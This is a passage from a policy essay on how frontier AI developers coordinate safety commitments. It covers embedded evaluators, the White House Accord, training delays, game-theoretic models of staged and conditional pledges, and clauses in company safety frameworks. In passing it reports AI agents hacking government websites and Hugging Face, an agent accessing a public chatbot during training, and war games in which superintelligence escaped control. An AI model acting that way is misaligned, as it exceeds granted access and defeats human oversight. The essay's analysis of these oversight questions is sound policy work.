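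METR can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. No other evaluator has this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, the biosafety group SecureBio conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower, and some of their stays are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week examination of OpenAI's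 alignment tests by Transluce staff. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The main dispute is over conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this rule and concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators.

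Researchers raised further objections in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

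OpenAI therefore has evaluators, but on weaker terms than Altman promised and than METR has at Anthropic. The difference is smaller in some respects than the critics suggest, because METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines at OpenAI, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Not everyone accepts Anthropic's arrangement as a good standard, either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time.

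By November, OpenAI was also giving a different reason for admitting evaluators. It presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* infers that political pressure forced the company to act, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it. California sued OpenAI over its safety record the same week. The lawsuit probably didn't prompt the programme, because Transluce dated its announcement 13 November and the terms would have taken time to negotiate. The Accord may matter more, because if OpenAI measures itself against it, the company can meet its obligations without giving anyone the access that Altman promised.

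### The Accord and the companies that would not slow down

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Dates for some of these steps followed in December.

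Amodei says the Accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. If his essay influenced the Accord, a weaker form of his proposal reached Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in under three weeks. It is weaker because an auditor can visit once a year, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators in the building all the time. But officials also had their own reasons to act. UA.News, citing Euronews, reports that AI agents had hacked US government websites. All six companies signed on the same day, so the signatures don't show whether any of them was following Anthropic.

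On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's delay of its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta could sign the Accord two weeks later without contradicting him, because the Accord sets no limit on speed.

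Zuckerberg seems to think each company can decide for itself when to wait. That works when a company finds a danger in its own model and expects to bear the consequences. It doesn't address the pressure to keep up with rivals, which is the reason the others gave for slowing down together. Still, Meta's delay is a reason not to assume that every delay is a response to another company's.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, took the opposite view and publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, but his statement didn't commit xAI to anything. After signing the Accord, xAI and Zuckerberg's company had promised much the same things.

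### The delay that no rival has yet matched

Unlike the summer's pauses, Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run was not prompted by an incident, according to the company. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models. *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (UA.News) adds that Anthropic held back some launches and the full internal use of an advanced model. Amodei may extend the delay if the safety work has not gone well enough by January.

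A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The statement announced no new delay. Altman and Brockman may have chosen the day because of Amodei, but they had probably settled on the substance before. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November.

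Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and they called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. On 30 November, each company was inviting the rest of the industry to follow its lead.

No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's delay by 3 December. That is weak evidence against imitation, since three days is little time to reschedule a pretraining run. OpenAI can also say that it slowed down first, because it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in late September. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of that decision as a reason for common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which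 an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) estimates that safety problems slowed OpenAI about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. If that is right, the delay has not set Anthropic back relative to OpenAI, although it may have set it back six weeks relative to Google or Chinese developers. The delay would then have hurt Anthropic's competitive position much less than its length suggests.

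Anthropic may even have been responding to OpenAI. Once a close rival has stopped for its own reasons, a developer can stop too without falling behind. Firms that pace together in Fudenberg and Koh's model rely on the same logic. Amodei doesn't give this reason, and the dates alone are not enough to establish that he had it in mind. But if OpenAI's pauses let Anthropic wait without falling behind, Anthropic's restraint depended on OpenAI's, even though Anthropic was not copying anyone.

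Other possible causes applied to both companies. The same commenter suggests that American developers worry less about China now that they have made it harder for Chinese companies to train on American models' outputs. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by going public on 19 November, 11 days before it disclosed the delay, according to UA.News. With that much money, it can more easily afford to wait, though its new shareholders may object.

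Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages anyway. In that case, the delay would have set Anthropic back very little, and rivals would have nothing to match.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

The companies followed one another most readily when doing so required the least of them. No company had to stop a training run to accept the 2023 commitments or sign in Seoul, and later signatories accepted the same text as the first. Letting in evaluators was a larger concession because evaluators learn company secrets. OpenAI matched Anthropic's words within a day, but then did not let evaluators talk freely with employees or see internal messages, the kinds of access most likely to expose something the company had not planned to show.

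Training pauses set developers back the most. OpenAI's pauses were responses to incidents, and Anthropic's summer pause also came after trouble with its own models, so none of them is good evidence that a company will accept a delay because a rival has. This is consistent with developers fearing that they will fall behind, but there are few cases. All of these pauses and delays became public between August and November 2026, and almost all of the evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI.

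The companies' share sales complicate the comparison. In September, OpenAI said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. If safety was OpenAI's reason, it gave up an early chance to raise money, which may have been worth more than several weeks of training. But companies also postpone share sales when they expect a poor price, and OpenAI might well have expected one because its agents had just attacked Hugging Face.

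Rivals took between 3 and 16 months to publish safety policies like Anthropic's, so Amodei could answer that imitation takes time. But a safety policy is still useful a year late, whereas a rival that takes three months to match a six-week delay will have had all six weeks to move ahead.

If Google, OpenAI or xAI postpones a major training run in early 2027, and no incident, law or summit explains the delay, that would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's Race to the Top than the promise of embedded evaluators. If a rival instead brings its next run forward while Anthropic waits, that would suggest that restraint by one developer can make the others race harder.

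## Splitting a commitment into stages

A developer that delays its next training run by six weeks may fall six weeks behind rivals that don't wait. It could instead wait one week, see whether its rivals have waited too, and then decide whether to wait another. A staged contribution is a burden that developers take on in steps like these. It suits parties that distrust one another, because each can stop as soon as another fails to do its share.

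### Why small steps need less trust

Suppose two developers, A and B, each give up 1 unit of value for every unit of safety they provide, and each gain 0.6 from every unit that either provides. If both provide 10 units, each gives up 10 and gains 12, for a net gain of 2. If A provides 10 units and B provides none, A has a net loss of 4. Providing all 10 units at once is better for A than doing nothing only if A thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that B will do the same.

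Now suppose they take ten steps of 1 unit together, and each stops if the other misses a step. A never has more than one unmatched unit, so it can lose only 0.4 on each step. If A thinks B will match either every step or none, it should start as long as it puts the chance of B matching above one in six. Each matched step earns A 0.2, so after two of them A can no longer end up worse off than if it had never started.

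Small steps protect A, but they don't give B a reason to match A's contributions. B saves 0.4 by withholding a unit whatever A does in that step, so it will provide the unit only to keep A contributing later. If both know that the tenth step is the last, both will withhold the tenth unit, because there are no later contributions to protect. They can foresee this at the ninth step, so they will withhold that unit too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither contributes anything.

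Cooperation can hold if nobody knows which step will be the last. Let δ be the chance, after each step, that there will be another. If both keep contributing, each can expect to gain 0.2/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that withholds while the other contributes gets 0.6 once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when

0.2/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.6,

so δ has to be at least two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, the developers can expect three steps including the current one, and three gains of 0.2 equal the 0.6 from cheating once.

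### Contributions that nobody can take back

Some burdens are reversible and others aren't. A can't take back a safety method once it has published it, but if it sets aside a tenth of its chips for safety research, it can return them to capability research next month, and B would then lose the benefit of A's whole contribution. Patient developers can start a reversible burden at its full level, because the threat of withdrawing it entirely is enough to keep each of them contributing.

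Lockwood and Thomas (1999), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two identical players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can raise it but never lower it. Each player sees all of the other's past choices, and would rather keep its own level fixed while the other player raises theirs. One of the paper's examples is nuclear disarmament, where each country would prefer to keep its stockpile while the other destroys its own.

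Irreversibility prevents backsliding, but also means A can punish B only by refusing to go further. If A contributed everything at the start, it would have nothing left to withhold, so the players have to move gradually. Lockwood and Thomas prove that once cooperation begins, it has to keep growing but never reaches the full level in finite time.

When benefits rise in proportion to contributions up to some limit, cooperation is possible only if δ is above a critical value. If the limit in the example is 10 units from each developer, the paper's equation gives a critical value of two-thirds, the same as before. When δ is above that value, the equation also gives the fastest schedule that neither developer would abandon.

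| Chance of another step | Size of each step compared with the one before | First step (units each) | Units each after ten steps | Expected gain for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 89% | 1.1 | 6.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 74% | 2.6 | 9.5 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 67% | 3.3 | 9.8 | 1.96 |

These schedules put the largest step first, because the prospect of later steps keeps a developer from withholding the current one. A timetable that starts with token steps and leaves the large ones to the end gives developers little reason to take the large ones. But a developer that doubts whether developer B will match any of its steps wants to risk little at first. It could test B with one very small step and then go straight to the largest.

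The developers do somewhat worse if each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before. Lockwood and Thomas show that cooperation then levels off below the best level, however patient the players are. Suppose A and B value safety equally, and each gains 5 ln G per period from G units of compute permanently set aside between them, at a cost of 1 per unit per period to whoever contributes it. The best total is 10 units, but with δ at 0.9 their total only approaches 9.5. Near 10, another joint step adds almost no net benefit, while each developer can still save by withholding its part. The shortfall shrinks toward zero as δ approaches 1.

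The paper also finds that a little reversibility helps. If players can reduce their cooperation by a small percentage, cheating becomes more profitable, but harsher punishment more than offsets the gain. A developer could apply this by lending chips or engineers to a joint safety project instead of giving them away.

### Joint projects that nobody finishes

Steps work less well for a project that is useless until it is complete. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) find that partners may fail to complete a project worth more than it costs when they take turns contributing, can't recover what they have paid and can't sign an enforceable contract.

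For example, suppose two developers take turns paying for a testing centre that costs 8 and is worth 6 to each of them, and each turn of delay lowers its value by 10%. When the centre is nearly finished, a developer will pay at most 0.6 to complete it, because it loses no more than that by waiting a turn for the other to pay. The option to wait limits every earlier payment in the same way. Working backwards from the last payment shows that the two would pay at most 6 in total, which is also the most that one developer would pay alone. The centre costs 8, so they never start.

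In an earlier example, A paid half the cost of a testing centre, and B paid the rest because A had no chance to pay more later. If A can pay again, B has a reason to stall. Admati and Perry contrast this with a subscription, in which nobody pays until the promised contributions cover the whole cost. With that arrangement, each developer can safely pledge 4, and each gains 2.

Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews published a more hopeful result in 2000. In an earlier version, as Lockwood and Thomas describe it, the players contribute at the same time, each contribution brings benefits in proportion to its size, and finishing may bring a bonus. With two players, no bonus and no final period, small contributions can achieve nearly the full benefit if the players value future benefits almost as much as immediate ones. Lockwood and Thomas add that nobody contributes if the discount factor δ is below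 the critical value.

A bonus for finishing can also prevent cooperation from unraveling when everyone knows which step is last. In the ten-step example, suppose each developer receives an extra 1 once all 20 units are in place, perhaps because a shared monitoring system then starts to work. A developer that withholds its tenth unit saves 0.4 but loses the bonus, so both provide it. They will provide the earlier units too if they expect a missed unit to end the project.

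A developer may also move slowly because a large early contribution would weaken its bargaining position. In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) show that concessions have to be gradual if either party can walk away at any time, a concession by one raises what the other gets by walking away, and walking away wastes some of the joint gain. In the contribution version, walking away can mean building a partial project with the money collected so far.

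Suppose the full testing centre costs 8 and is worth 5 to B, while a smaller one costs 5 and is worth 4 to B. If A pays 5 at the start, B gets the smaller centre for nothing, so it will pay at most 1 of the 3 still needed for the full one. If A instead pays in small amounts and waits for B to do the same each time, B can't stop paying and still have a useful centre funded by A alone.

### If-then commitments

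AI developers have mostly tied stages to what their models can do. Under most of the frontier safety policies that companies began publishing in 2023, once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer must have safeguards ready or wait until they are. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls such promises "if-then commitments" and the capability that triggers the safeguards a "tripwire."

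In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if even a determined user would fail to get such help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights. To avoid being caught unprepared, the developer can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

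Such a promise can win support from people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect danger soon also expect the safeguards soon, while the others expect to pay for little more than tests. The promise is conditional but still unilateral, because its trigger is the developer's own model.

The leader usually reaches a tripwire first, so it bears the burden first. Suppose it gets there six months before its closest rival and needs three more months to finish its safeguards. If it waits, its lead shrinks to three months. If it also publishes the safeguards, the rival can have them ready in time and may not need to wait. A developer far behind the leader can make the same promise and bear no burden for years.

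This is partly fair, because the leader has the most dangerous model and would be harmed least by losing some time. It can also avoid the delay by preparing early. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready. But the leader also runs the first tests, and it has the strongest reason to deny that it has reached a tripwire.

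The tests leave room for a developer to deny that its model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can safely test whether untrained people can build a weapon with the model's help, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A poor score suggests that the model is far from the tripwire. A good score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky also warns that a model may look less capable than it is if the testers don't prompt it well. OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened their promises to pause with competitors in mind. This isn't surprising, because the first developer to keep such a promise is put at the greatest disadvantage.

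### The Accord's dates

The White House Accord defines its stages by date. CNA reports the milestones that government officials and the six signatories set on 3 December 2026.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
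| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Had an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

With shared dates, no company has to go first. The companies hire auditors a month before their standards are due, so each can see which of the others have hired one before it finishes its own standards. But this also means an auditor may at first have little to measure a company against.

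The last milestone is weaker than the others. The companies committed to having standards by the end of January, but said only that they "will aim to" hold the board review by then, so a company that misses the review date won't strictly have broken a promise.

None of these steps slows a training run. Skipping one would save a company little and embarrass it in front of the government, so the companies may well meet every deadline. That would show they can keep to a shared timetable, but it would be weak evidence that they would accept a joint delay. The last date announced so far is in January, and heavier obligations would need their own stages.

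### The stages of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a much more demanding sequence for states. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. The group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

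*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists the opening stages. Each country first declares its computing infrastructure. All countries then pause new training runs but can keep running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier companies publish their research methods, but not their model weights.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same time and the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

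Plan A has no fixed last step. The second pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved the safety problem, so neither country can count on a date after which cheating carries no penalty. But Alexander argues that the countries shouldn't take too long, because treaties break down. The nuclear treaties START and New START held for decades before the latter expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

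*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a deal like this has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years, which is equivalent to a 93% chance of surviving each year. With the payoffs of the ten-step example, cooperation needs at least a two-thirds chance of reaching the next step, so the steps could be almost six years apart, but cooperation would fail if they were ten years apart. The estimate is a guess and the payoffs are invented, but frequent small steps do leave each country with more to lose by cheating.

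Some of the contributions are irreversible. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms by publishing its research methods, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. In return, the scenario locks in part of the American advantage in computing power. Lockwood and Thomas's results suggest that the United States should publish its methods in instalments, since it couldn't take them back if China stopped cooperating.

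Computing power creates the opposite problem, because the countries keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the deal broke down, the race would restart faster than the one they had stopped. The scenario therefore makes the new computing power easy to destroy. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, where each could destroy its own chips before the other seized them. Kokotajlo also argues that both countries would lose more from a breakdown with every year the deal lasted, because they would have more computing power to destroy.

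Staging is worthwhile only if this safeguard works. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if the original race carried only a 10% risk of extinction, a breakdown when far more computing power is available could make matters much worse. The objection is weaker for anyone who thinks the original race would almost certainly have ended in disaster.

The AI Futures Project also takes seriously an alternative called Plan S, in which countries stop making AI more capable. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group as saying it would prefer Plan S if a deal were stable and more capable AI did little for safety research. A country that thinks the deal will break down has more reason to use the time before then to build AI that can help with that research.

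### Choosing the steps

A step should be small enough that a developer can bear the loss if nobody matches it, but large enough to be worth checking. Developers can easily divide a delay into weeks, and they can expand outside evaluators' access from one model to the whole company. A secret is harder to divide, because a developer that has told a rival how its best method works has nothing left to hold back. Very small steps also take time, so they may be too slow for a hazard that grows every month.

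| What starts the next step | Who bears the first cost | How a developer might avoid the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A date | Everyone at once | Postpone the date |
| A capability | Usually the leader | Redefine the threshold or test less thoroughly |
| The other developer's last step | Whoever goes first, for one step | Claim that the other's step was incomplete |

An accident is a poor trigger because it may come too late. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games on AI, and in many of them the United States and China agreed on a drastic shutdown, but usually only after a superintelligent system had escaped control.

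When the steps are small, it matters less who goes first. Lockwood and Thomas find that very patient players can do almost as well taking turns as moving at the same time. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would set America back less than it seems to, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress and would slow down too. In case he is wrong, the first American step should be reversible.

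### Signs that the stages are failing

A postponed date is the easiest warning sign to see. One postponement may have an innocent explanation, such as an auditor who isn't available until February. Postponement is more worrying when a developer delays the burdensome steps but completes the easy ones on time, or sets no new date.

Redefined thresholds are harder to judge, because developers learn more about testing and should sometimes improve their definitions. Timing helps to distinguish these improvements from attempts to avoid an obligation. A developer has little to gain from revising a threshold long before any model comes close to it. But if it raises the threshold just after a model has scored near the old one, outsiders should assume that it wants to avoid the next step unless it can show otherwise.

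The people who set the stages can also cause them to fail by adding new ones. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2014), in *Project design with limited commitment and teams*, study a manager who can fix a project's goals only when the team is close to finishing. The manager keeps extending the project as it progresses, and should let the team decide its size unless she can commit early enough. A regulator could have the same problem if it demands more each time developers approach the agreed goal, since developers that expect this have less reason to hurry. It could avoid this by fixing in advance the conditions for ending each stage.

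If B misses a step, A can wait until B provides the missing unit and then carry on, instead of abandoning the arrangement. In the ten-step example without a known end, B would gain 0.4 by withholding its unit, but in the next round it would miss a joint gain of 0.2 and lose 0.4 by catching up. B therefore doesn't benefit from cheating as long as δ is at least two-thirds, the same threshold as when A stops forever. Waiting is also much safer when B's delay might be an honest mistake, because one missed date doesn't restart the race.

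## Making a commitment depend on what others do

When B misses a step, A has to decide how to respond after the harm is done. A could instead announce its response in advance by promising an amount that depends on what B contributes. B would then know how A would react to each of its choices, which may change what B chooses.

### Raising a burden or lowering it

A developer can offer to do more if others join, or reserve the right to do less if they don't. For example, developer A might promise 6 units and offer 2 more if developer B contributes, or promise 8 units but reserve the right to drop to 6 if B contributes nothing. The amounts are the same under both promises, since A provides 8 units if B contributes and 6 if it doesn't.

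Upward and downward conditions have different effects when nobody is sure what B has done. Under an upward condition, A starts at 6 and adds more only after B shows that it has contributed, so B has a reason to let outsiders check. Under a downward condition, A starts at 8 and stays there until it can show that B fell short. This keeps more safety in place while the facts are unclear, but it draws out less information, because B benefits from secrecy if it has contributed nothing.

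A downward condition is easier to abuse than an upward one. A developer that wants to do less can look for a rival that has fallen short, and among half a dozen companies it will usually find one. It can't use an upward condition this way, because that condition never lowers its burden below the starting level.

### Matching offers

In a matching offer, A adds a fixed amount for every unit of safety that B buys. Suppose A adds 1.5 units. B then gets 2.5 units for a price of 1, or 0.40 per unit, and keeps buying until another unit is worth only 0.40 to it, which happens when the total reaches 10. B has then paid for 4 units and A for 6, so they reach the joint optimum and share the cost in proportion to their benefits.

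| A's promise | A buys | B buys | Total | A's net gain | B's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 units whatever B does | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.75 | 7.17 |
| 1.5 for each of B's units, otherwise nothing | 6 | 4 | 10 | 7.82 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 for each of B's units, otherwise nothing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8.75 | 3.17 |
| 6 units, plus 1.5 for each of B's | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10 | 5.42 | 7.61 |

The offer of 1.5 works only if B believes that A would otherwise do nothing. If B ignores the offer and A then buys 6 units for its own protection, B's net gain is 7.17, compared with 5.21 if it accepts. If A does nothing, B buys 4 units after the offer expires and gains only 1.55. B should accept if it thinks the chance that A will buy anyway is less than about 65%. If the offer has no deadline, B can wait and accept later.

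A developer that has publicly promised safety and hired hundreds of people to work on it will struggle to convince anyone that it would do nothing, so its good record weakens its offer. Even if A could convince B, A would have little reason to offer as much as 1.5, because it would gain most by offering 0.5. That would leave the total at 6 but shift two-thirds of the cost to B.

A can avoid the bluff by matching B's purchases on top of what it would buy anyway, as in the last row of the table. It commits to 6 units regardless of what B does, plus 1.5 for each unit B buys. B then buys 1.6 units and A adds 2.4, which leaves both better off than if A had bought 6 units and B none. A pays 84% of the bill. Few people would call that fair, but the arrangement doesn't depend on a threat that B may not believe. Each extra unit is worth less to A than it costs, so A has to bind itself to buying them,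 perhaps by paying in advance into an account that a third party controls.

Delay is harder to match at these rates. If A waited six weeks in exchange for B waiting four, A would lose two weeks of its lead. Two close rivals could probably agree only to match delay week for week.

### How many have to join

A promise among several developers can have a minimum-participation threshold, so that it takes effect only once enough of them have signed. Suppose each of five developers can accept a burden of 1, and every developer gains 0.3 for each one that accepts. If three accept, each of those three bears a burden of 1 and gains only 0.9. If four accept, each of the four has a net gain of 0.2, and if all five accept, each has a net gain of 0.5.

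If the threshold is four, a developer that sees three signatures knows that its own signature will bring the agreement into force, so it gains 0.2 by signing. But the developer that stays out gains 1.2 without committing to anything. All five would prefer to be the one that stays out, so they may all wait for the others to sign.

A threshold of five removes the temptation to refuse, because anyone who refuses ends the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar rule and takes effect only once 44 named states have all ratified it. The drawback is that a single refusal leaves everyone without an agreement. If each of five developers is 90% likely to sign, independently of the others, they meet a threshold of five only 59% of the time and a threshold of four 92% of the time. When one developer is certain to refuse, requiring unanimity amounts to promising nothing. Tech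 Trenches made this complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 slowdown pledge.

An agreement can also require its signatories to reach a certain combined size before it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A similar rule for AI might require signatories to own a combined 80% of the computing power used for frontier models. A company could then block the agreement on its own only if it owned more than 20% of that computing power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a lot of bargaining power.

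### Charging the shortfall to whoever caused it

Jobst Heitzig, Kai Lessmann and Yong Zou proposed a scheme for commitments that parties renew every period in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding* (2011), a paper about climate agreements. Each party has a base share. When someone falls short, that party owes more in the next period and the others owe less, while the total stays the same:

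next share = base share + α × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

The parties choose α, which sets how severe the correction is. Suppose A owes 6 units a year, B owes 4, and α is 2. If A contributes its full share and B contributes nothing, B's shortfall is 4 and the average shortfall is 2. The next year, B owes 8 units and A owes 2. Once B has contributed its 8 units, A's share returns to 6 and B's to 4.

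If B defaults, it saves 4 but loses safety worth 2.04 to it, for a net gain of 1.96. A year later it pays 4 more than usual, so defaulting is a mistake if B sees at least a 49% chance that the arrangement will last another year. With α at 1, the extra payment would be only 2, and B would prefer to comply only if it saw at least a 98% chance of another year.

The penalty doesn't make anyone less safe, because A and B together still provide 10 units in the year B makes up for its default. If A instead punished B by cutting back, both would soon want to forgive the default and start again, so B might not take the threat seriously. The scheme also compensates A, which loses 3.07 in the year of the default and saves 4 the next year.

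The scheme doesn't work well against a party that keeps refusing. If B doesn't contribute the 8 units either, A's next share under the formula is below zero, so A would do nothing. B also can't make up some AI burdens later. It can do twice as much safety research next year, but it can't retrieve a dangerous model after publishing the weights.

### The clauses in company policies

The best-known conditions in AI companies' safety policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses what happens if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may relax its own safeguards against that danger. It must judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk,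 acknowledge the change publicly, and show evidence that it is still more protective than the other developer.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the clause, however, a rival's release is not enough by itself, and OpenAI would still need some safeguards. Less conspicuously, the framework also has OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

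OpenAI's argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, since strict safeguards on its model achieve less if terrorists can already get help from a rival's unprotected model. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If OpenAI's model escaped, the harm would be no less because a rival had been careless. The rival's carelessness may even be a reason for OpenAI to take more care, since the world would then have two escaped models to deal with. Yet the clause covers every category of danger that OpenAI formally tracks, including AI that improves itself.

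It is unclear whether the clause will last. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, kept the Preparedness Framework in use. But the newer document also has its own deployment rule, with no exception for rivals' conduct: if too much risk remains, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced it. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to that framework's April 2025 update as the standard for judging its newest model. No rewritten version appears to have come out by early December, so the clause was probably still in force then.

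Anthropic's original pledge to pause training applied regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this with a promise to delay only if Anthropic is leading AI development and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

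Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He told *TIME* that without a fixed threshold, the danger might grow slowly and never reach a moment that sets off an alarm. Another problem is that if every company promised to pause only when it was in the lead, at most one would have to pause, and none would if the top two were level. A rival could also release Anthropic from its promise just by catching up.

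The same policy also contains a condition that can raise the company's obligations, a commitment to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts. A company can also hold back without having promised to. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from release between February and June, probably giving up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic therefore began the delay in the same month that it dropped the pledge. This is evidence against the theory that it had simply stopped caring, but a rival deciding whether it can risk waiting too can't rely much on restraint that nobody promised.

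Amodei's latest essay makes Anthropic's position less clear. He thinks AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He makes no exception for a company that is behind. Taken literally, this commitment is stronger than Anthropic's written policy.

Google DeepMind's condition is broader and vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It argues that safeguards at one company do much less for society if the rest of the field lacks them. That is true of a weakest-link measure such as security against theft, but the company did not limit the condition to such measures. A rival can't tell from this wording how much it would have to do to keep Google DeepMind's safeguards in place.

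### When several companies have downward clauses

A clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards when rivals do may look modest, but it can lower safeguards much further when those rivals have similar clauses. Suppose developers A, B and C each keep their safeguards at level 10, and A and B may each drop to the average level of their two rivals. C, which has made no commitment, drops to 4. A can then drop to 7. B now has one rival at 7 and another at 4, so it can drop to 5.5, which lets A drop to 4.75. If both keep using their clauses in full, they end up at 4 with C. C's drop of 6 levels therefore leads to a further drop of 12 levels across A and B combined.

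OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the offending rival would limit this fall. If A and B had to stay one level above C, they would fall no further than level 5. But OpenAI hasn't said how much more protective it would be.

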